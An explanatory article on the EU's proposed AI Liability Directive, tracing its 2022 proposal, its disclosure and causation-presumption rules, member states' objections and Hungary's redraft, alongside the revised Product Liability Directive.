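# The EU AI Liability Directive, 2022 to 2025: the proposal, the dispute and the withdrawal

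## Liability for harm caused by AI, and the two proposals of September 2022

The AI Liability Directive was a proposed European Union law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to prove their claims in national courts. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 28 September 2022, together with a revision of the EU's rules on defective products. The revision became law in 2024. The AI Liability Directive never reached a vote of the full European Parliament. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so on 6 October 2025. Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) noted in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* that EU law still has no general liability regime specific to AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that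 Socialist and Green members of the Parliament wanted such rules back.

### Fault, proof and opaque systems

When one person's conduct harms another, European legal systems mostly apply fault-based liability. To receive compensation, the injured person (the claimant) must prove that they suffered damage, that the defendant did something wrong, such as breaching a duty of care, and that this fault caused the damage. A claimant who cannot meet this burden of proof loses the case, even if the defendant was to blame.

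Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove fault, and the defendant must pay for the damage however careful it was. The EU has applied a version of this rule to manufacturers since 1985. For example, someone burned by a faulty kettle must prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

*Commission revises liability rules* (2022), a Table.Media news feature from the day after the launch, uses an imaginary accident to show how AI complicates liability claims. A self-steering street sweeper rams a baby carriage and injures the infant. The possible defendants include the maker of the AI, the maker of the sensors, the firm that runs the fleet and the public utility that ordered the cleaning. Even if the parents could prove that the fleet operator skipped a safety update, they would still need to show that the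 missing update made the system drive on, and that driving on led to the injury. The second step is easy enough to prove, but the first depends on the workings of software that the parents have no access to and that its own makers may be unable to explain.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) states that it may be excessively hard to prove that a specific input, for which someone is responsible, caused the specific output that did the damage. This is even harder when a system keeps learning, because it may no longer behave as it did on the day of the accident by the time an expert examines it. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022), a paper with case studies of cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education, lists continuous learning, unpredictability and opacity among the properties that make causation hard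 to prove.

The Commission expected the cost and length of such cases to deter some victims from suing. Where victims did sue, judges might adapt the existing rules case by case to reach a fair result, which would make it hard for companies and insurers to predict what they owed. Governments might also act separately, leaving companies that sell across borders with 27 different liability regimes. The national AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal already mentioned initiatives to clarify liability.

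### How the EU makes a directive

An EU law normally starts with a proposal from the Commission. The European Parliament assigns the text to one of its committees, where one member, the rapporteur, drafts the committee's position. Other committees may add opinions before the full Parliament votes. Meanwhile, officials from the member states review the text in a working party of the Council, the institution that represents national governments. Parliament and the Council must agree on the same wording. If the law is a directive, each member state must then write its content into national law by a deadline, a step called transposition.

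The revised Product Liability Directive completed the legislative process. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a procedural note, records that the Commission proposed it in September 2022, the European Economic and Social Committee gave an advisory opinion in January 2023, and Parliament voted on a compromise between the institutions in March 2024. By late September 2024, only the Council's approval, the signatures of the two presidents and publication remained.

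The companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, stalled much earlier in the legislative process. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a running history of the file, the proposal went to the Legal Affairs Committee with Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, as rapporteur. Work then paused until the EU had adopted the AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets safety and transparency duties for AI systems but gives victims no general right to compensation. In the Council, the Working Party on Civil Law Matters held only preliminary discussions. The Commission could still withdraw the proposal at that stage because the Council had not acted on it.

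### From the expert group to the least intrusive option

The Commission had begun preparing in 2018, when it set up an expert group on liability and new technologies. In November 2019 the group reported on how certain characteristics of AI strain national liability law. The Commission published a report on the same problem in February 2020 and promised to address the risks of AI while encouraging its use.

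The Parliament cannot propose most laws itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so, and it then did in a resolution of 20 October 2020 that Voss had drafted. The resolution asked for more than the Commission would later offer. It called for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems, roughly the people and companies in control of running them. Claims over other systems would still be based on fault, with some help for claimants on proof. High-risk systems are those in categories that lawmakers single out for their potential harm, which in the later AI Act include recruitment and credit scoring.

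A public consultation ran from 18 October 2021 to 10 January 2022 and drew 233 responses, from 21 member states and some countries outside the EU. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported easing the burden of proof and introducing strict liability with mandatory insurance. Most businesses considered strict liability disproportionate. They, and smaller firms especially, were more open to easing the burden of proof, but warned against shifting it entirely to defendants. Respondents were self-selected, so the numbers are a poor guide to opinion across the EU, though they show fairly clearly where each group stood.

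The Commission compared three options:

- measures to ease the burden of proof, and nothing else;
- the same measures plus strict liability and mandatory insurance for AI uses with a particular risk profile;
- the same measures first, followed by a review of whether strict liability, possibly with insurance, was necessary after all.

In its impact assessment, the Commission scored the policy options on effectiveness, efficiency, coherence and proportionality, and the staged option scored highest. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave a positive opinion with comments in April 2022.

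For the first stage, the Commission chose the rebuttable presumption, which it called the "least interventionist tool". Under such a presumption, a court takes a fact as proved unless the defendant disproves it. The claimant must first establish certain other things, so the presumption is milder than a full reversal of the burden of proof, where the defendant would have to clear itself from the outset. The Commission feared that a reversal would expose companies to more liability and hold back innovation. The directive helped victims only through such presumptions and court orders to disclose evidence.

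The European Commission put off strict liability, pointing to differences between national legal traditions and arguing that the AI products most likely to endanger the public were not yet widely on the market. The Parliament therefore got the milder half of its 2020 request and a promise that the Commission would consider strict liability later. Euractiv, a news outlet that covers EU policy, had reported on a leaked draft before the official launch.

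The Commission presented these measures as helping businesses as well as victims. In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies planning to adopt AI named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. An economic study for the impact assessment put the benefit of common rules at 5 to 7% of the production value of the relevant cross-border trade. The Commission used estimates of this kind to calculate an additional market value of between EUR 500 million and EUR 1.1 billion in 2025.

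The Commission assembled these last estimates to support its own proposal, and nobody could check them against results because the directive never applied. Much of the estimated gain was to come from avoiding fragmentation, so it shrinks if member states would have left their liability laws alone anyway. The survey figure is ambiguous, because a company that names liability as an obstacle may be worried about uncertainty or may simply prefer to be liable less often. A law that helps claimants eases only the worry about uncertainty.

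### Who could sue whom, and for what

The two proposals of September 2022 took different approaches to liability. The revised Product Liability Directive gives eligible victims a right to compensation. The AI Liability Directive would have helped people prove claims they already had under national law, without creating any new right. Both relied on disclosure of evidence and rebuttable presumptions, and this similarity later contributed to the argument that the AI Liability Directive was unnecessary.

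| | AI Liability Directive | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | Fault | A defect in the product, without proof of fault |
| Who can sue | Any victim with a claim under national law, including companies and public bodies | Natural persons only |
| Whom they can sue | Anyone at fault, including providers, deployers and hackers | The manufacturer and, if it is outside the EU, also the importer or certain other firms |
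| Damage | Any damage for which national law grants compensation | Death, injury, and loss of property or data, with exceptions for professional use |

Here, a provider is the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work.

The European Commission's *Commission Services analysis of the links between the proposal for AI Liability* (2024), a note to the member states' delegations, illustrates the differences with a street-cleaning robot that hits a baby stroller and hurts the child. The parents could sue the manufacturer under the product rules by claiming that the robot was defective. They could also sue the cleaning company, the producer or anyone else at fault under national fault-based law, with the AI Liability Directive easing their burden of proof. The choice matters if the robot worked as it should and the cleaning company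 used it recklessly, because the company would be at fault but the robot might not be defective.

If the same robot damaged a car belonging to a small company or to the police, the owner could not claim under the product liability rules, because only natural persons can invoke them. The owner would have to bring a fault-based claim, and the AI Liability Directive would have applied to it.

In the officials' third case, an insurer uses an AI system to set the premium for a life insurance policy, and the system discriminates against an applicant, who pays too much. If incorrect training data caused the discrimination, the applicant could bring a fault-based claim against the system's provider. If the insurer entered wrong information about the applicant, the claim would be against the insurer as deployer. The product rules would not help in either situation because they do not cover this kind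 of economic loss. The same reasoning applies to car insurance, even though the AI Act does not class a system that prices car policies as high-risk.

The Commission had acknowledged this limit from the start. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) on the product rules gives the example of a person who fails a job interview because of discriminatory recruitment software. That person would have to turn to national liability law, and the AI Liability Directive "could assist". Of the Commission's examples, the ones about discrimination make the best case for a second directive. Product law already dealt with physical injury by a machine, however imperfectly. Software that turns people down for jobs or overcharges them causes no injury in the sense of product law, and it is already widely used.

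### The revised Product Liability Directive

Only one of the two proposals became law, as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, dated 23 October 2024, which replaces the 1985 directive. It defines software as a product, which settles an old argument over whether it was one. It covers AI systems whatever their level of risk. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

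A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers also remain responsible for what they still control, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from its own update or from its failure to supply an update necessary for safety.

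The directive compensates for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property other than the product itself, and for the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data in professional use. It covers financial losses only when they follow from covered damage, such as wages an injured person cannot earn. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives a recent example: JPMorgan, the US bank, leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent, and under the directive a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

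Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain a court order requiring the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the defect is established, the court presumes the causal link if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

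A further presumption seems to fit opaque AI systems best. If technical or scientific complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult for the claimant to prove, even after disclosure, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

Manufacturers keep an important defence, known as the state-of-the-art or development risk defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time of sale or while it still controlled the product. The test is what was knowable in general, so a company's own ignorance is no excuse. AI developers might invoke the defence often, since their systems fail in ways that nobody predicted. Member states may keep existing rules that exclude the defence, and may under certain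 conditions introduce new ones for specific categories of products.

Member states must transpose the new directive by 9 December 2026. Its rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December. A correction in May 2026 set that date, because the original wording, "after 9 December", would have left products launched on the 9th under neither the old directive nor the new one.

Many governments have been slow to transpose the new Product Liability Directive. In June 2026 the law firm Faegre Drinker found that only Hungary had finished and that 13 member states, including France, Spain and Poland, had made no significant progress. The firm's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) also reports that the national drafts diverge, although the directive largely forbids member states to be stricter or more lenient than its text. Finland planned to exclude the state-of-the-art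 defence. The Finnish and Swedish drafts would also make it easier for a claimant to have a court presume a defect or a causal link, because they require the claimant to face difficulties rather than "excessive" difficulties.

The German parliament passed the transposing law on 8 October 2026, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas 2026) described it as the first comprehensive overhaul of German product liability law since 1989. In Austria, Januschewsky found only a ministry's draft as of 4 December, with no government bill before parliament. A directive binds governments, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot invoke it directly against a private company and has to hope that the courts can interpret the old national law in line with it.

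## The directive's two tools: orders to disclose evidence and a presumption of causation

The AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants in two ways. Under Article 3, a court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. Under Article 4, the court would presume part of the causal chain between the defendant's fault and the claimant's loss. Both articles had conditions, which the following invented case illustrates.

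Suppose an employer screens job applications with an AI system. The system's instructions require complete CVs, but the employer uploads only the first page of each. An applicant whose relevant experience is on page two gets a low score, and the system rejects her before anyone at the company reads her CV. She wants compensation for lost salary. Whether that loss counts as damage would depend on national law.

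### Getting the evidence

The applicant does not know what the employer uploaded. Before suing, she could ask a court for a disclosure order, but only if the employer or the system's provider had already refused her request for the evidence. A court would not presume any breach from that refusal, according to recital 17 (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) of the European Commission's *adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)* (2022). Hacker, a law professor, pointed out in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2022) that EU law allows a court to count a refusal to give information against the defendant in discrimination cases. Hacker accepted the difference because the applicant could then seek a court order.

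To get that order, she would need facts and evidence "sufficient to support the plausibility" of her claim. She could produce her full CV, the job advertisement and a rejection email that arrived within a minute. The final AI Act might help a little more, because it gives people a right to ask a deployer what role a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them. The European Commission's *Commission Services considerations on the possible substantive amendments to the AILD* (2024) gives recruitment as an example. The explanation could confirm that the system rejected her, but it would not have to cover the data the employer put in. The employer could still reply that good candidates are often rejected and that she had not shown that anything was wrong.

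Hacker feared that many claimants would fail at this point, as they often do under a similar test in discrimination law. He proposed requiring only proof of damage and of an AI system's involvement, unless the claimant competed with the defendant and might be after its trade secrets. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), also criticised the vague wording. Italy worried instead that early disclosure would encourage unfounded claims, according to the Council of the European Union's *Comments from Member States* (2024), which collects the views of 14 governments. Hacker's concern seems more serious in the applicant's case, because she would need some sign of a mistake that only the employer can see, and the proposal gave judges no guidance on how strong that sign had to be.

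Article 3 applied only to high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools. The AI Act requires companies to keep detailed records on these systems, and the Commission did not want the liability rules to impose similar record-keeping on everyone else. Hacker considered this limit the biggest problem with the procedure, because other systems can also do serious harm. The Dutch government raised a further difficulty with systems that belong to a listed category but that the provider concludes are not high-risk, as the AI Act allows in certain cases. The proposal did not settle whether a claimant could challenge that conclusion in the liability case or would first have to go to the market surveillance authority.

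A court could order only disclosure necessary and proportionate to support the claim, and it had to weigh trade secrets and other confidential information. The instructions, the file that the employer uploaded for the applicant and the log of her application would probably pass this test, but the provider's model and the other candidates' files probably would not. To protect a trade secret, the court could limit who saw the documents or attended the hearing. Once she had sued, the court could also order the employer to preserve evidence.

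If she sued the employer and then wanted the provider's records, she would first have to make "all proportionate attempts" to get the evidence from the employer. Poland thought this could be excessively difficult for injured people. France asked why courts could not also order disclosure from importers and the bodies that certify AI systems, since they might hold useful evidence too.

If an employer disobeyed a disclosure order during the lawsuit, Article 3(5) would have the court presume the breach that the evidence was meant to prove, here a failure to follow the instructions. The employer could rebut this presumption by showing that it had uploaded complete CVs. The Commission preferred this sanction because other ways of enforcing an order could delay the case and add to its cost.

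The presumption had two gaps. Austria noted that it seemed to cover only orders made within a claim for damages, so an employer could ignore an earlier order without triggering the presumption. It also applied only to evidence the defendant had "at its disposal", so an employer that had never kept the logs could say it had nothing to disclose, even if the AI Act required it to keep them. The second gap looks worse because it would reward poor record-keeping. Hacker wanted the rule to cover evidence that a defendant was legally required to have.

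### The half of causation that a court would presume

Suppose the employer hands over the one-page file. The applicant can now show a mistake, but she still has to connect it to her lost salary. This requires two causal links, from the employer's fault to the system's output (the low score), and from that output to the damage (the lost job). Article 4 presumed only the first link.

That link depends on the system's internal workings. Hacker illustrates the problem with a bank whose face recognition software mistakes a customer, Ms Smith, for a robber. The bank freezes her accounts, and she misses payments and loses her home. Women appear in only 25% of the developer's training images. Even if Ms Smith can prove this, a system trained on balanced data might have misidentified her too, because no such system is always right. The presumption would have put the burden of that uncertainty on the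 defendants.

EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* reproduces the three conditions, all of which had to hold:

- The claimant proves the defendant's fault, or the court presumes it after a disobeyed disclosure order. The fault must be a breach of a duty of care "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred".
- It is reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault influenced the system's output or its failure to produce one.
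- The claimant proves that the output, or the failure to produce one, gave rise to the damage.

Belgium and France objected to the first condition. In Belgian law, breaking a legal rule is in principle a fault, whoever the rule was meant to protect. France expected courts to get caught up in arguments about the purpose of each rule.

The applicant could probably avoid such an argument. For deployers of high-risk systems, Article 4(3) named breaches that satisfied the condition, including failing to use or monitor the system in line with its instructions and giving it data that was not relevant to its purpose. She would do better to rely on the instructions, because the first page of a CV is relevant but incomplete. The employer could answer that the instructions did not clearly require the whole CV or, if national law required negligence as well as a breach, that it had taken reasonable care.

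The Commission gave one example that meets the second condition and one that doesn't. If a company uses a system outside the limits set for its operation and damage occurs there, the breach has probably influenced the output. Failing to register the system with an authority is unlikely to have influenced it. Leaving out most of someone's work history is much closer to the first example, though the employer might argue that the system scores mainly the personal statement on page one. Hacker noted that the text did not say who had to establish the likelihood, so member states could let judges investigate it themselves.

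Opinions differed most on the third condition. Hacker expected it to be the easiest to meet, because the damage happens to the claimant directly and AI makes it no harder to prove. The Dutch government expected it to be extremely difficult to meet. Its example was an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair. The AI may have failed to recognise the chair, or it may have recognised the chair but the steering failed, and the claimant cannot easily tell which.

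The applicant can easily show that the score ended her application, because the rejection was automatic. Showing that it also lost her the salary is much harder, because the employer could point to forty other candidates and say that it would have hired one of them anyway. Article 4 would not help her answer that. The Netherlands wanted the presumption to cover the whole connection between fault and damage, which would have helped her far more.

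If she met all three conditions, the court would presume that the missing page had caused the low score. The employer could prevent this by showing that she had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. The Commission meant this exception, in Article 4(4), to encourage companies to disclose evidence. Austria asked whether an employer that obeyed a disclosure order could then argue that she no longer needed the presumption. France saw a risk that a claimant who obtained an inconclusive expert report would be left with neither proof nor the presumption.

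The employer could also rebut the presumption, in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. It might run her complete CV through the same version of the system. If the score stayed below the cut-off, the missing page made no difference. The employer can run this test far more easily than a rejected applicant can, which is a good argument for putting the burden on the employer. It would also have to pay for any expert evidence supporting its rebuttal. Hacker cautioned that claimants would often still need their own experts to prove the breach.

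The Dutch government thought that so many conditions would make claims harder to prove in the Netherlands than they already were. Article 1(4) partly addressed this by letting member states keep rules more favourable to claimants. But the Dutch argued that the exceptions in Article 4 conflicted with that freedom, and that defendants would use them to prolong cases.

### Other defendants and other systems

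If the applicant sued the provider instead, she would have to prove a breach of at least one of the AI Act duties listed in Article 4(2). These concerned the quality of the training data, transparency, design for human oversight, accuracy and security, and prompt correction or recall of a faulty system. The court would take the provider's risk management into account. These provisions would not help her much if the system worked properly on the data it received. Ms Smith would have a better case, because she could rely on the duty about training data.

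Belgium asked why the list seemed to be closed for providers but open for deployers. According to Recital 26, the AI Act was meant to set the requirements for high-risk systems exhaustively, so only those requirements would count against a provider. Deployers could also have other duties under EU or national law.

If the screening tool were not high-risk, for instance because its provider had validly assessed it that way, the applicant could not use Article 3 and would depend on whatever disclosure national law allowed. The revised Product Liability Directive has a similar disclosure rule for systems at every level of risk, but it does not cover her kind of loss. She would have to prove a breach of some other duty of care, since the employer would not have the AI Act's duties for high-risk deployers. The presumption would then apply only if the court found it "excessively difficult" for her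 to prove the link from fault to output. She could point to the system's opacity without having to explain how it worked. The employer could answer that its logs were simple enough for anyone to follow.

Poland asked whether the difficulty should be judged objectively or from the position of the particular claimant. The answer could decide a case, since a large trade union can afford an expert and an individual perhaps cannot. Belgium questioned the distinction between high-risk and other systems, because a low-risk system is not necessarily easier to understand. This objection seems right, since the AI Act sorts systems by the harm they might do, which has little to do with how hard it is to prove what went wrong inside them.

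The presumption would apply to private users only if they had materially interfered with the way the AI system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. If a family used an app to rank babysitters, for example, a rejected babysitter could not invoke the presumption merely because the family had switched the app on and used it as intended, but might be able to if the family had ignored the instructions when choosing the settings.

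### When a recruiter makes the final decision

In many companies the system would only recommend a rejection, and a recruiter would confirm it. Recital 15 excluded such cases, where a human assessment and a human act had caused the damage and the AI had only provided information or advice. The European Commission reasoned that a claimant could trace such damage to a person, as in any case without AI.

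This works if the recruiter reads the CV. If the recruiter glances at the score and clicks "reject", the applicant finds it just as hard to prove that the missing page lowered the score, but the directive no longer helps her. Hacker warned that the wording gave companies a reason to have people "rubberstamp" the output. Belgium quoted the warning and asked that the directive cover both situations, since people review many important decisions before they take effect.

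Frattone agreed that recital 15 had weakened the directive considerably, but thought the courts could have repaired it. The argument, published in Verfassungsblog, is based on the Schufa judgment, which concerned a credit agency whose scores lenders used to decide on loans. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on the score. By analogy, a judge could have held that the recruiter's click was not really a human assessment if the system's recommendation had substantially shaped it.

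That reading is plausible, but Schufa concerned data protection law, and it was uncertain whether courts would apply it to the directive. The applicant would also have to show how heavily the recruiter had relied on the score. The AI Act's right to an explanation might help, although the employer would be the one providing it. Changing the recital would have been much simpler than relying on Schufa.

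### The July 2024 update and the duty to monitor

After the EU had settled the text of the AI Act, European Commission officials circulated the *Updated version in light of changes in the AI Act* (2024). Most of the changes aligned the proposed directive with the Act, such as replacing "users" with "deployers" and updating cross-references to match the Act's new numbering.

Two changes to Article 4(3) went further. The first required a deployer's input data to be "relevant and sufficiently representative", which would have given the applicant a somewhat better argument about one-page CVs. The second added a separate ground against deployers that failed to monitor a high-risk system or, where appropriate, to suspend it. Bertuzzi (2024), in *Updated AI liability proposal sent to EU legislators, with some significant changes*, reported that new wording might significantly expand deployers' liability.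 Austria considered the changes minimal. On monitoring, Austria seems closer to right, because the 2022 text already covered a failure to monitor a system in line with its instructions.

Belgium doubted that the new ground would help claimants at all, because monitoring normally starts after a system has produced an output. If the applicant relied on the employer's failure to check the system's rejections, the employer could easily rebut the presumption by arguing that a later check would not have changed the score she had already received. Hacker had made the same point about human oversight, using the example of the bank's failure to check the match before it froze Ms Smith's accounts. Belgium suggested presuming the link from output to damage instead.

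The objection is strong for a single decision but weaker for a system in constant use. If the employer had looked at the rejections in March, it might have noticed the missing pages and stopped using the system before the applicant applied in April. Its failure to monitor would then have influenced her score. She would need to know about the earlier rejections to argue this, and a disclosure order might not cover them.

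In a companion note, the officials listed other AI Act duties that lawmakers might add to Article 4, without taking a position on any of them. One requires employers to assign the oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For each duty, the officials asked whether it was directly intended to protect against the damage a claimant might suffer. France named several of the same duties in its comments and also asked about the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

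### The review that could have led to strict liability

Article 5 would have required the Commission to review the directive within five years of the transposition deadline, which would have been two years after entry into force. If the directive had entered into force in January 2025, the Commission's report would have been due by January 2032. The Commission would have examined whether Articles 3 and 4 were working, and whether operators of certain AI systems should be liable without fault and required to carry insurance. It could have attached a new legislative proposal to the report.

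Strict liability would have spared the applicant from having to prove that the employer had broken its instructions, but it would not by itself have established that she would have got the job. The review did not commit the Commission to anything, because it also had to consider the effect on AI uptake, especially among smaller companies.

To prepare for the review, the Commission would have set up a monitoring programme, and member states would have sent it data every year. It planned to use court cases, out-of-court settlements and the incident reports that the AI Act requires. These records would have covered people like the applicant poorly, because such people may never learn that they missed out on an interview because of a missing page.

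## The dispute over whether the directive was needed, 2022 to early 2025

Kroet reported in *Incoming European Parliament to work on AI liability rules* in July 2024 that members of Parliament had put the AI Liability Directive on hold until they agreed on the AI Act. Both of the directive's tools relied on the Act's categories and duties, so until negotiators settled those, nobody could say exactly which claimants the directive would help.

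The delay weakened the directive's position. By the summer of 2024 the AI Act was law and the revised Product Liability Directive nearly was, so opponents could ask what a third law would add. Some law firms later mistook steps in the passage of the Product Liability Directive for progress on the AI Liability Directive. Inside Privacy, a blog by the firm Covington, made this mistake about the informal agreement between Parliament and the Council in December 2023, and other firms made it about Parliament's adoption of the text in March 2024.

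Industry associations wanted the proposal dropped or at least reconsidered. CCIA Europe, which represents IT and telecom companies, told Kroet that more liability rules were "highly questionable and likely unnecessary". BSA, a software industry group, asked Parliament and the Council to check first whether they still needed the directive. The German industry federation BDI argued in *AI Liability Directive* that excessive liability could push companies to do more than the AI Act requires.

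The Commission's cautious proposal had firm opponents. Consumer groups wanted a liability law for AI, but some wanted a different law from the one proposed. Agustín Reyna, the head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, called the directive "the missing piece of the puzzle". Euroconsumers, another consumer group, objected to a law based on fault, which it thought consumers could hardly ever prove. It wanted them to have to prove only their damage and that an AI system was involved.

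### Overlap with the two other laws

Opponents mainly argued that EU law already covered harm caused by AI. France told the other governments that injured people could often rely on the revised Product Liability Directive, which does not require proof of fault. Denmark pointed to the AI Act, which defines the responsibilities of providers and deployers and lets people complain to the authorities.

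The argument is largely right for bodily injury and damage to private property, but not for the rejected job applicant, the overcharged insurance customer or the small company whose car a robot hits. In *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, a study for the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, Hacker (2024) concluded that the EU still needed the directive for such cases. According to LexBlog, the study's list of harms outside the product rules included discrimination, violations of personality rights, damage to professional property and pure economic loss (financial loss without injury or property damage). A defective product can cause some of these harms, but, as MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* points out, the product rules would not help a victim of discrimination by defective software prove their case.

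The AI Act fills less of this gap than the product rules do, because a fine paid to the state does not compensate the victim. This is most obvious with the systems the Act bans outright. A company that uses one faces an administrative fine, but the Act gives people harmed by the system no claim for damages. Belgium asked why the AI Liability Directive left these victims out as well.

France also cited the Act's public database, which lists contact details for those responsible for registered high-risk systems. A victim could use it to find out whom to sue, but not what went wrong. The AI Liability Directive would also have let people ask a court for evidence before suing, which the product rules do not allow.

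Some opponents made the milder argument that the EU should see how the new laws worked before adding another. Experience with the Product Liability Directive would show whether people injured by AI could prove their claims, but it would show little about losses that directive does not cover.

### National law and its differences

France also argued in *Comments from Member States* that its own law was adequate. Under French law, a judge can order measures to secure evidence before a lawsuit if the applicant has a legitimate reason. During the lawsuit, the judge can order the defendant or a third party to produce documents, and can fine them if they refuse. Judges may also infer causation from circumstantial evidence when direct proof is difficult. France concluded that its law already met most of the requirements of Article 3. It also objected to making claimants approach the defendant before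 asking a court for evidence from others.

Other governments described similar advantages. Sweden said that its disclosure rules largely matched the proposal's. Croatian law already presumes negligence, so the defendant has to disprove it. Czech law imposes strict liability for some damage caused by vehicles, objects and business operations. Czechia feared that special fault-based rules for AI would draw attention away from these options, which it considered better.

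The same comments show that a victim's chances depend heavily on the country. Danish law has no measures to help a victim identify whom to sue. Austria generally does not allow claimants to collect evidence before a lawsuit, and Lithuanian courts can order disclosure only once a claim is before them. France thought a victim who sued several companies before finding the right one could recover the legal costs of each action. In Finland, that victim would have to pay the costs of every company wrongly sued and could not pass them on to the right defendant.

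These differences support the argument that companies and victims face 27 liability regimes, but the directive left so much to national law that it would have removed only some of the differences. They are a better argument for a more ambitious law than for the Commission's proposal.

### The missing court cases

Czechia found it difficult to judge whether the rules were necessary "when we do not yet have any experience with such cases". *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU’s AI Liability Directive* (Bertuzzi, 2024) listed the lack of court cases among several governments' objections. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of the European Parliament, said in January 2025 that many stakeholders she had met knew of no case that would fall outside existing law.

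The lack of cases may mean that existing law works well enough, or that victims do not sue because they cannot get the evidence, as the Commission had predicted. The number of lawsuits cannot show which explanation is right. Complaints, insurance claims and settlements would be more informative. Hahn's point also does not establish whether a victim covered by the law could prove the claim.

The Netherlands suggested workshops in which governments would work through concrete cases, identify the problems and then simplify the text accordingly. LexBlog noted reports that other governments supported the idea. Workshops could have shown where national law fails a claimant, which was the point in dispute, though not how often such harm occurs.

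### Fourteen governments on a complicated text

Governments had doubts before they saw the updated text. According to France, at a working party meeting on 17 May 2024 most member states expressed major reservations about continuing the negotiations. Hungary, which chaired the Council's meetings in the second half of that year, nevertheless asked governments for written comments on Articles 3 and 4, and fourteen replied.

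| Government | The proposal in general | The presumption of causation |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Minimal help for victims, doubtful value beside the product rules | Acceptable, but national stakeholders disagreed on the conditions |
| Belgium | Too complicated for its benefits; AI rules would fit better in the Product Liability Directive | Should cover the link from output to damage |
| Croatia | No overall verdict | Accepted |
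| Czechia | Too early to judge the need | Needs considerable simplification |
| Denmark | Should cover only high-risk systems | Should go no further than a rebuttable presumption |
| Finland | Strong opposition to disclosure before a lawsuit | Very difficult to understand |
| France | Negotiations should not resume | Too imprecise and complex |
| Italy | Early disclosure hard to reconcile with national law | Acceptable if it does not become disguised strict liability |
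| Latvia | Strict liability worth considering, particularly for banned systems | Fault could be very difficult to prove |
| Lithuania | Position not final; disclosure before a lawsuit goes too far | Could stay, with fewer conditions |
| Netherlands | Support for the aims, doubts about the text | Support for the tool, but the conditions would burden claimants |
| Poland | No overall verdict | Test for systems that are not high-risk too vague |
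| Portugal | No overall verdict | No comment for the moment |
| Sweden | Support for the aim, doubts about the need | Should go |

Only France asked to end the negotiations. Sweden wanted to make compensation easier to get, but its objections to both tools would have left very little of the directive. Croatia, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Austria all accepted a rebuttable presumption in some form. The written comments were therefore less hostile than the headlines about them, although 13 governments sent none.

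Governments on both sides complained about complexity. France's most technical objection concerned systems that are not high-risk. French law distinguishes a legal presumption, which binds the judge once its conditions are met, from a judicial presumption, which the judge may draw from the evidence when proof is difficult. Article 4(5) combined the two by making a binding presumption depend on whether the judge considered proof "excessively difficult". France feared long arguments over this test and unequal treatment of victims. Complexity was the best founded of the four objections, since even governments that wanted to help victims found the text hard to use, but it could be addressed by redrafting.

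### Hungary's shorter Article 4

Hungary tried to do that in the Council of the EU's *Presidency Discussion Paper on the AI Liability Directive Proposal* (2024), dated 25 October. Its redraft of Article 4 made these changes:

- It removed the reference to a "duty of care", which had raised the question of what each rule was meant to protect against.
- It removed the words "reasonably likely" from the condition linking the fault to the output.
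- It dropped the condition about the link from output to damage, although the claimant would still have had to prove that link.
- It no longer distinguished high-risk systems from others, and the lists of AI Act duties disappeared.
- Defendants could no longer block the presumption by showing that the claimant had access to enough evidence, and claimants over other systems no longer had to show excessive difficulty.
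- Member states gained more freedom to decide whether the presumption should apply to private users.

This addressed many of the written complaints. The rejected applicant would no longer have had to argue whether the screening tool was high-risk or whether she could have obtained the evidence herself. She would still have had to prove that the low score caused her to lose the salary, so the Netherlands did not get the wider presumption it wanted.

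But most of the conditions that made Article 4 complicated also protected defendants, so removing them made the text shorter and easier to read but more favourable to claimants. This made the redraft harder for Denmark and Italy to accept. Denmark had warned that applying the presumption to all AI systems would press companies to adopt safeguards meant for high-risk systems even where they were not needed, and Italy had warned against disguised strict liability.

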